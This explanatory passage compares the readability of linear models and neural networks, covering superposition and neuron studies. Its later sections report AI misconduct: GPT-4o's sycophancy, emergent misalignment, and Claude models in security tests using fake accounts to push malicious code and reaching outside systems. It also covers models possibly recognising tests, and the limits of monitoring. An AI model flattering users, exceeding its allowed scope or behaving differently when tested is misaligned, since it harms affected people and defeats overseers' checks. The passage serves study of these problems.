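Haufe and colleagues (2026) would answer that people usually want explanations for purposes that involve the world, such as checking a diagnosis, making a discovery or choosing a treatment. They conclude that nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing how its data arose, and they extend this to GAMs. For those purposes they are right. But a developer also has questions about the function itself, and for these the reply succeeds:

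| Developer's question | Are the weights enough? |
|---|---|
| What score will this application get? | Yes |
| How will the score change if a clerk corrects the recorded debt? | Yes |
| Whose scores will change if we halve the penalty for late payments? | Yes, with the applicants' records |
| Can we stop collecting a feature without changing any score? | Yes, if its weight is zero |
| Which feature moves scores most among our applicants? | Only with each feature's standard deviation |
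| Is this feature related to repayment? | No, this takes data on borrowers |
| Would very different weights predict equally well? | No, this takes the training data |
| Will paying off debt make a borrower more likely to repay? | No, this takes an experiment or causal assumptions |

A weight on a protected attribute such as sex shows that the model takes sex as an input and how many points it adds, but not whether the model exploits a difference between men and women or corrects for one. Suppose women score five points lower on a hiring test than men who would do the job equally well. A model that adds five points for women gives equally good candidates the same result, and deleting the term would put women at a disadvantage. A regulator who saw only the weight might take it for favouritism. Where the law forbids any use of sex as an input, the weight is enough to show a breach, whatever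 its purpose.

One of the main uses of a readable model is to compare the signs of its weights with what experts know, and the reply also supports this use less than it seems to. The comparison requires understanding in addition to the model, as the asthma weight showed. It can also do harm when the variable with the unexpected sign is a suppressor. A doctor who distrusted the negative weight on age in the blood-pressure model might set it to zero. The 20-year-old and the 70-year-old would then get the same score, although only the younger patient's pressure is abnormal.

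## Why a neural network's weights do not explain its behaviour

Each weight in a linear model gives exactly how much the output changes when one feature changes, though people can still draw wrong conclusions about the world from it. A neural network's weights also fully determine its output, but nobody can tell from a single weight how the output responds to anything. A network with only two neurons shows why.

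### A network with two neurons

Suppose an online shop uses a small network to screen orders for fraud. The feature x₁ is 1 if the customer's card comes from abroad and 0 if not, and x₂ is 1 if the delivery address is abroad and 0 if not. The network computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2 × h₂

The shop checks an order by hand if the output is 1.

| Card from abroad (x₁) | Address abroad (x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
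|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A manager might ask how much suspicion a foreign card adds. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the output if the address is at home and subtracts 1 if it is abroad. So x₁ has no single weight like the one debt has in the loan model. A linear model trained on these four orders would give both features a weight of zero, which is the average of the two effects, and would predict 0.5 for every order.

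The effect of x₁ on the output depends on which neurons are above zero. When both are, the route through h₁ contributes 1 × 1 = 1 and the route through h₂ contributes 1 × (−2) = −2, for a total effect of −1. When x₁ + x₂ is between 0 and 1, h₂ stays at zero, so only the route through h₁ counts and the effect is +1. The manager therefore cannot work out a feature's effect from the weights alone, but must also know which neurons are on, which depends on the input.

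For any fixed combination of on and off neurons, the network is a linear model. Two neurons allow at most four combinations, and each further neuron doubles the limit. With 300 neurons, the limit exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of these combinations never occur, but in a large network too many do for anyone to list all the linear models.

Because of the non-linear step, no feature in the shop's network has a single effect on the output. But the network is small enough for a person to understand, so it is not a black box. The neuron h₁ counts the foreign items in an order, h₂ counts those beyond the first, and the output is h₁ minus twice h₂.

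### The same function with different weights

Now multiply the two weights that go into h₁ by 10, and divide the weight that comes out of it by 10:

h₁ = max(0, 10x₁ + 10x₂)

output = 0.1 × h₁ − 2 × h₂

For an order with a foreign card and a home address, h₁ is now 10 instead of 1, but it still adds 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the output. The output stays the same for every possible input, because max(0, 10z) equals 10 × max(0, z). Any positive factor would do. (For h₂, one would have to multiply its constant as well.)

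A linear model's weights also change when the lender switches from thousands of dollars to dollars, but the lender can look up the unit. A neuron's value has no unit outside the network, so a developer can't tell whether a weight of 10 or 0.1 is large or small. Only certain combinations of weights keep their value, such as the product of the weights into and out of h₁, which is 1 in both versions. The order of the neurons is also arbitrary, because swapping two neurons together with all their weights doesn't change the output.

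Training can set the scale of the weights without making that scale meaningful. Suppose the developer adds a penalty on squared weights. If c is the factor on the weights into h₁, the penalty from this neuron's three weights is 2c² + 1/c². This is 3 when c is 1 and reaches its minimum of about 2.83 when c is about 0.84. Training would therefore push the incoming weights toward 0.84, a value that comes from the penalty and has nothing to do with fraud.

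### Two mechanisms for one task

The shop's developer could also have ended up with a different network:

g₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

g₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

output = g₁ + g₂

This network compares the card with the address instead of counting foreign items. It gives the same output as the other network for each of the four orders, and if those are the training examples, both networks have zero error. Training measures only the output error, so it does not favour either mechanism. Which mechanism a network learns depends on its random starting weights.

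The difference shows when the inputs change. Suppose the shop later enters 0.5 for a neighbouring country, and an order arrives whose card and address are both from there. The counting network gives h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, so the shop checks the order, but the comparing network gives 0, so the order goes through. The developer never decided how the shop should treat such orders, and the training data didn't determine it.

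### What size adds

Chris Olah, who helped found the field of mechanistic interpretability, compares a network's weights to a compiled computer program. A compiler turns source code with named variables into machine code without those names, so an engineer who has only the machine code has to work out what each memory location holds. In Olah's analogy, a neuron corresponds to a memory location, and mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse engineer the program. A network is harder to reverse engineer than ordinary software in one respect, because its intermediate quantities never had names.

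Some of these quantities may have no human name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines a concept as information that one can recognise as the same across different contexts. This definition includes concepts that make sense only within the machine. A network could use such a quantity as consistently as the loan model uses debt, and a person could learn to measure it without being able to say what it stands for.

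A network may also spread a quantity over several neurons. Suppose it uses two quantities, a and b, and one neuron holds a + b while another holds a − b. If a is 3 and b is 1, the neurons' values are 4 and 2. The next layer can recover a as half their sum and b as half their difference, so the network loses no information. But a researcher who studies either neuron alone finds a mixture of a and b, and deleting that neuron damages both quantities.

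*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found this kind of spreading in AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. The study compared explanations based on single neurons with those based on principal components, which are the weighted sums of neurons that vary most from image to image. The principal components captured more of what the network did and were easier to interpret.

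### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron is easy to interpret if it responds to one concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of a neuron whose value is large at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere. If raising or lowering that value also shifts the output towards or away from things related to blue, a researcher can reasonably call it a neuron for blue. A polysemantic neuron responds strongly to several concepts that people see as unrelated. The best-known example, in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

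The usual explanation for such neurons has been superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) starts from the convenient case in which every neuron has its own feature. Here a "feature" is a quantity the network represents internally, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve, not one of its inputs. A network that needs more features than it has neurons can't give each feature its own neuron, so it may store several features in overlapping combinations of neurons.

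For example, a network can store three features in two internal values, which may be negative:

| Feature present | Value 1 | Value 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the two values by the numbers in that feature's row, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. If only A is present, the totals are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so the layer correctly reads 1, 0 and 0. If A and B are both present, the values are 0.5 and 0.87, and the layer reads 0.5 for both A and B, half the correct value.

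This interference matters little if the features are rare. If each of the three is present in 1% of cases, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only about 0.03%. The network can therefore represent a third feature with only rare errors. With thousands of values instead of two, it can represent far more nearly separate features than it has values.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes between the two ideas in its title. Superposition requires more features than dimensions, the values that hold them. The neurons with a + b and a − b are polysemantic without superposition because they hold two quantities in two values, and an analyst who finds the right weighted sums can recover both exactly. No weighted sums can recover A, B and C exactly in every case.

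Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding". Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite the values of a layer's neurons as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. The features are often easier to name than the neurons, but the rewritten values only approximate the originals, so researchers study a substitute for the network.

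### The claim that neurons are already clean

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish this view, rejected it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers, including himself, had misread the original evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, and used to work at OpenAI.

His estimate concerns Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, and it counts "poles" instead of neurons. In many current language models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u. It passes g through a function that is close to zero when g is very negative and close to g when g is large, then multiplies the result by u. The sum g turns the neuron on or off, and u can make the neuron's value positive or negative, with each sign counted as a pole. Which pole is positive is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of the weights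 in u and of the neuron's outgoing weights leaves the model's output unchanged.

In preliminary audits, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and the researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. They found similar results in models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI judged about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Anthropic's raters that year scored the median neuron in a small language model 0 out of 14, meaning they could form no hypothesis about it.

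The rise from 1.7% to 90% exaggerates how much anyone has learned about a given neuron, because the models, the tools and the unit of counting all changed. Since each neuron has two poles, the 10% of poles that fall outside the main group could belong to as many as 20% of neurons. Even a neuron with one job at each pole can have two unrelated jobs. Cammarata warns that the figure depends on what counts as a single thing. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so whether it has one job or several depends on how weak a response the analyst counts. He treats the percentage as a rough indication, and says that in small samples of strong responses about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures.

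His evidence from InceptionV1 is a better test of superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after he retrained it at the same size and on the same data, with later improvements to its architecture. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions represented broader categories, such as cars in general, where a larger version had neurons for particular kinds of car. If networks store unrelated things together when they run out of neurons, the small versions should have had the most confusing neurons instead.

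Cammarata also re-examined the circuit that had introduced the idea. In 2019 he and Olah had found a neuron for cars that fed into a set of neurons for dogs, and they interpreted this to mean that the network stored "car" in a combination that later neurons would read back. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars detects a V shape they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

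He explains most of the remaining cases by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect more things in small steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end of training would find the combination arbitrary. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the claim harder to refute, because a patient researcher can find a path of small steps between many pairs of things. The right way to check it is to watch the neuron during training, as Cammarata did.

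Other researchers quoted in the same summary were less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford regards the essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings are understood. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture significantly. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Nanda also thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be true, because knowing what most neurons respond to is a small part of knowing how they work together. Cammarata concedes that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

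### Tests of what single neurons do

The essay relied heavily on its author's judgement of what counts as one job. In November his colleagues published measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), with Cammarata as a co-author. They studied another open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which like Kimi uses only some of its experts for each token.

They first tested how many neurons matter at a time. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the values in the experts' neurons to zero and measured the model's loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss rose by 2.9%. If it had been 2 before, the typical probability the model gave to the right token would have fallen from 13.5% to 12.8%. Most of the influence came from the strongest values, roughly the top 3% and the bottom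 3% of each neuron's range.

Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's responses into "modes" according to which neurons had caused them and which neurons used the result. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that was far more important than the rest. One neuron responds to Colorado and, in a rare mode, to tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each, and other models tried to use the descriptions:

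- **Detection.** Given a description, a model predicted whether the neuron would respond to a passage with 95% accuracy, where the other passages were random text.
- **Simulation.** The researchers removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its strong values with ones that a model had guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that any such replacement could have repaired.
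- **Synthesis.** A model wrote texts that made neurons respond more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection result is weaker than it looks because random text is an easy contrast. A description such as "Colorado" will separate passages about Colorado from random ones even if the neuron responds to all the Rocky Mountain states. The problem is worse when the neuron rarely responds. If it responds to one passage in a thousand, and the predictor is wrong about 5% of passages of either kind, then among 100,000 passages the predictor would catch 95 of the 100 real cases and wrongly pick out 4,995 others. Simulation is a harder test because the guessed values replace the neuron's real ones in the model, but it covers only the strong responses.

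testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised the work but pointed out that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether such techniques apply to models whose architecture is secret. At least some of them probably do.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what a neuron adds to the model as well as which inputs make it respond. For each token, a language model keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. A neuron always adds the same list of numbers, multiplied by its current value. To interpret these lists, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, a method from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) that shows which concepts a model is ready to put into words.

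One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to a question about a password-cracking tool, which is called John the Ripper, and to a question about the fourth Gospel, whose author is John. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model's output towards "John". An automatic description of the neuron's inputs missed this connection, and from those inputs alone the neuron looks polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated concepts.

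Shone and Dunlap tested three common objections to studying neurons:

| Objection | What they found |
|---|---|
| A neuron mixes unrelated concepts | It contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer |
| Meanings change from layer to layer | A neuron's contribution kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers |
| Facts are spread over many neurons | Usually they had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but those neurons mostly stood for related concepts |

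The 1% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. The "John" neuron counts as having one meaning because it adds one thing, but predicting when it will respond still requires a list that includes both password crackers and Gospels. The J-lens may also be poorly suited to neurons whose contribution is hard to put into a word. The result on facts is the most useful of the three, because people often assume that information spread over many neurons is unreadable. A fact can be spread out in this way, as the third objection holds, and a researcher can still read it from the neurons.

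In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons chosen for what they respond to and contribute detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's contribution by hand steered a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need training. Both results would be unlikely if the neurons' meanings were arbitrary.

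*How Language Models Make Analogies* (2026), from the same month, reached nearly the opposite view of single neurons. It looked for abstract patterns, such as the tipping point, that can appear in stories on many topics and in many languages, and divided each neuron's activity among patterns, topics and languages. Most of the activity of one neuron in a middle layer was tied to the tipping point, but this was unusual. Most neurons contributed to many patterns, topics and languages, and only sets of neurons separated a pattern from its topic.

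The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Cammarata, like Tigges and colleagues, relies mostly on strong responses, and a neuron that looks specialised when it responds strongly may still contribute a little to many other things. Patterns and topics are also correlated. Some topics have more tipping points than others, so even a perfect tipping-point neuron would show some activity for those topics. These two factors can't account for everything the analogy study found, but they mean that neither set of percentages refutes the other.

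### How many neurons a single token needs

Even if Cammarata is right about most neurons, a person who wanted to follow one output would still have to go through all the neurons that matter for it. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep for each token if the loss could rise by 2.9%, the same increase that Tigges and colleagues allowed. The models ranged from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that they use all their parameters for every token.

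| Family of dense models | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron had a perfect label and a person spent only ten seconds on each, going through the neurons needed for one token would take about a week of full-time work in the smallest model and about 20 weeks in the largest.

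The study also questions how sparse the Goodfire model is. Tigges and colleagues left out one expert that is always in use. With it included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, although 12% is enough if all the neurons are ranked together. In two other models with experts, neurons looked unusually selective partly because the model had already sent similar tokens to the same expert. When inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not run this check on the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

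These numbers don't measure whether a label fits its neuron, so they don't change the 90% estimate. inneratom-ai plans to study that separately. A person with a narrow question also doesn't need every neuron that affects the loss. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as the features from sparse autoencoders do. They used this to trace circuits, the sets of connected neurons behind a particular behaviour. A researcher who asks why a model completed a sentence with "John" may therefore need only a small part of the model, though the answer won't explain the rest of it.

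### Readable neurons, misleading connections

Labelling the neurons would also leave the weights between them unexplained. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that superposition occurs in a language model's residual stream but not in its neurons. (The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the part of each layer that contains the neurons.) The residual stream needs compression more than the neurons do, because it has to carry information from every earlier layer in a limited list of numbers. Superposition in the neurons would also cause too much interference, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. A method that splits a model's weights into separately useful pieces found fewer such pieces than neurons, as one would expect if the neurons were not in superposition.

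If this is right, someone could read the neurons correctly and still be misled by the connections between them. In the earlier example with features A, B and C, if one neuron writes A into the two values and a later neuron reads B from them, the effective weight between the two neurons is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5. This weight does nothing useful and exists only because three features share two values, but someone who saw it would conclude that the network uses A as evidence against B.

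*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) calls such connections interference weights and defines them as irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Anthropic's researchers had already seen many connections in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues trained a single-layer language model so they could score each connection by how much it affects the output and whether it helps. If researchers could identify interference weights reliably, they could delete them and read the rest. Until then, a large weight between two well-labelled neurons may play no role in what the model does. Unlike a suppressor's weight, which describes its linear model correctly, an interference weight can mislead people about the network itself.

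Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, also questions whether anything added to the residual stream has a fixed meaning. He trained a single list of numbers that steers a language model towards a different task when added at each of four strengths. He also found two lists that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. The shop's small network also responds differently at different strengths. Raising x₁ + x₂ from 0 to 1 turns the warning on, and raising it to 2 turns it off again. Hewitt searched for lists that behave this way, so his result doesn't show that ordinary neurons do, but it does mean that a label tested at one strength may fail at another.

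In Lipton's terms, readable neurons would give a network some decomposability. The linear probe from earlier would benefit most, because a weight of 0.7 on neuron 212 becomes informative once somebody knows that the neuron responds to French. But decomposability also requires the weights and calculations to make sense, and interference weights make them harder to interpret. Simulatability would hardly improve, since labels don't reduce the number of neurons a person has to go through.

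The spam filter with 10,000 words is also too large to keep in mind, but a person can check its ten largest contributions without misunderstanding them, because the contributions are added together. In a network, the effect of one neuron can depend on the others. A shop employee who knew that h₁ counts foreign items and h₂ counts those beyond the first would have a correct label for every neuron, but would still have to work through the sum to find out that a foreign card is harmless when the address is also foreign.

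## What opacity means for the developer

People usually ask a developer for something narrower than an explanation of the whole model. An applicant wants to know why the model turned her down. A hospital wants to know how a model will perform on patients unlike those in its training data. A manager wants a fault fixed without damage elsewhere, and a regulator may want assurance that a model never does a particular thing.

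### Four questions about a model

The developer can explain one output of the linear loan model by picking a baseline and listing each feature's contribution. A neural network provides no such list, but the developer can run it again with a changed input. If the network refuses an applicant but approves her when the developer deletes a late payment from her input, the developer knows, as surely as with a linear model, that she would have been approved without it. But the developer has no formula that shows which changes to try, and the answer for one applicant may not hold for the next. The search is even harder with a chatbot, because a question in English has no short list of features to change.

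Developers can reason about new inputs more easily when the model is linear. Suppose incomes run from zero to $200,000, debts from zero to $100,000 and late payments from zero to ten. The lowest score is then 600 − 200 − 400 = 0, and the highest is 600 + 300 = 900. The developer can work this out without testing the model on any applicants.

A developer can calculate limits for a network's output too, but they tend to be wider than the output's actual range. In the online shop's network, the output is h₁ − 2 × h₂. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, then h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, which puts the output between −2 and 2. The output actually stays between 0 and 1, because h₁ and h₂ rise together, which the calculation doesn't account for. This gap usually grows from layer to layer, so developers of large networks mostly try inputs and look at the results. For either kind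 of model, knowing the possible outputs doesn't show whether they will be right.

Before changing the penalty for late payments in a linear model, the lender's developer can list every past applicant whose decision would change. In a neural network, no single weight represents late payments, so the developer usually corrects errors by training the network further on corrected examples. This changes many weights at once. Those weights affect the network's outputs for other inputs, so the developer has to retest everything that worked before.

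Developers can also prove that the loan model never behaves in a particular way. For example, it never refuses an applicant who has no late payments and whose debt is at most three-quarters of her income. For neural networks, Barceló and colleagues showed that checking whether given facts settle a decision is coNP-complete, and developers usually test a sample instead. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. So 3,000 tests without a failure rule out failure rates above 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A chatbot that holds a million conversations a day could still fail a thousand times a day. This limit applies only if the tests resemble real use and the developers thought to test for that failure.

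### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's standard tests had generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but their worries were more about tone and style. Nobody flagged sycophancy, and the release process included no test for it. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

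By Sunday 27 April, the company had watched early use for two days and could see that the model was misbehaving. That night, engineers changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, it described several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that guide reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

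Invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the total reward is a weighted sum of the primary signal and user feedback:

| Reply | Primary signal | User feedback | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Training favours the honest reply under the first weighting and the flattering one under the second, with the switch coming when feedback's share passes 37.5%. This reward formula is a linear model that anyone can follow, but a developer can't tell from it what the network will learn. For example, a developer couldn't predict from the formula whether a model rewarded for praising a poor poem would also agree with someone who wants to stop taking medication.

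OpenAI's explanation, which it presents as an early assessment, concerns the model's training. One could test it by retraining the model without each change in turn, but the post reports no such experiment. It also doesn't trace the sycophancy to any weights or neurons. OpenAI could still repair the model because it had kept an earlier version whose behaviour it knew from use, but going back meant losing whatever the update had improved.

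### Emergent misalignment

Developers can try to explain a behaviour by identifying which training data or rewards produced it, and test the explanation by changing the data or rewards and training again. They can also look for the parts of the trained model that produce the behaviour, and alter those parts to check. Researchers have used both methods to study a fault called emergent misalignment.

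Jan Betley and co-authors reported in 2025 that language models trained to write insecure code also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They had fine-tuned the models, meaning that they trained finished models further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that this did not happen when the training answers contained secure code, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational. The second comparison suggests that insecure code alone isn't enough to cause the malicious behavior and that the apparent purpose of the training answers matters.

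Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, GPT-4o fine-tuned on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Good advice on the same subjects had no such effect. Reinforcement learning also produced the fault. It trains a model with scores, which carry much less information than written examples, so the researchers suspected that training was strengthening something already in the model.

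To look for it, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most. Then they steered the model with each feature by adding a multiple of it to the model's internal values while the model answered. They kept the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.

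The strongest of the ten features responds, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) notes that subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced such answers, almost completely in the model trained on insecure code but less in the one trained on bad legal advice.

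Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model had already learned to imitate many kinds of people. A model imitating a malicious person is more likely to write insecure code, so fine-tuning on such code strengthens the malicious persona and brings out its other behaviours too. The steering experiments support this account better than a resemblance between the feature and the behaviour would, because changing the feature also changed the behaviour.

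This explanation is still incomplete. Steering with the toxic persona made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it produce more falsehoods, which other features could do. OpenAI's follow-up paper, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that raising some features whose activity had fallen during fine-tuning also restored good behaviour, though lowering them in the original model often did little harm. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open-weight models, where steering with single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Its search of a million web documents for text linked to these features repeatedly found stories about villains and domination, which suggests that the personas came from such text.

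Reading the features revealed some warning signs that behavioural tests missed. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, the toxic persona feature became more active with as little as 5% bad data, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. But the researchers knew which fault to look for, could produce it easily and had a program to grade it. They acknowledge that a developer searching for an unknown fault after months of training would have none of these advantages.

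Fine-tuning on only 120 examples of secure code repaired the misaligned GPT-4o, lowering its misalignment score on the test to 0%. Fine-tuning on good health advice worked almost as well, but the model was then more likely to write insecure code than after training on secure code. A developer who checked only for malicious answers would have thought this second repair nearly complete.

### Incidents in security tests

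In 2026 several models did harm outside the tests meant to measure them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with deliberate internet access and without its usual safeguards. The model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, among other things, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. At a rate of nine in 43, someone who ran the exercise only three times would have had about an even chance of seeing nothing wrong.

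In four other incidents, Claude models gained access to outside companies' systems after a partner's supposedly sealed test environment connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two tendencies in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. These tendencies explain the models' actions roughly as a loan officer's motives explain a refusal. They help people predict what a model may do elsewhere, but they don't identify the mechanism inside the network that produced the actions.

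Newer models behaved better in AISI's exercise, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. One explanation is better training, and the other is that the newer models could detect that they were being tested. The test results alone can't settle this, because they are consistent with both explanations, which imply different behaviour in ordinary use. Someone with the weights could look for a feature that is active when a model treats its situation as a test, suppress it and run the exercise again. Worse behaviour would favour the second explanation, although suppressing a feature can also have other effects.

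Developers also monitor what their models do, during training and in use. Monitoring covers real situations that a tester may not have imagined, but somebody has to search the records, which can be hard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one such search. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search had missed, and Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and a Claude model reviewed them. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

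That is good evidence about one kind of misconduct, which leaves visible traces in text, but weaker evidence about misconduct that doesn't involve the internet, since the first scan would usually have missed it. The search did find four known cases, but that is a small test, and the reviewer was itself a black box.

Monitors can sometimes read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. After Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for writing insecure code, it mentioned a "bad boy" persona there. OpenAI considers such text useful for now but warns that it may not remain useful. The chain of thought is also an output, and it may leave out what actually produced the answer.

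### How much a developer can promise

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes the fourth kind of claim, that something is absent. It claims that severe misalignment is very unlikely to run through a model's behaviour without anyone noticing. It gives four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the particular training these models received, and an assessment of their behaviour. Anthropic considers misalignment "unlikely" on two of these grounds and only "somewhat unlikely" on the other two, so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them.

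Combining evidence helps most when the sources can't all fail for the same reason. Suppose two tests each catch a misaligned model 80% of the time. If they fail independently, both miss it 4% of the time. If they fail in the same cases, such as when the model recognises a test, both miss it 20% of the time and the second test adds nothing. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

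METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, its reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

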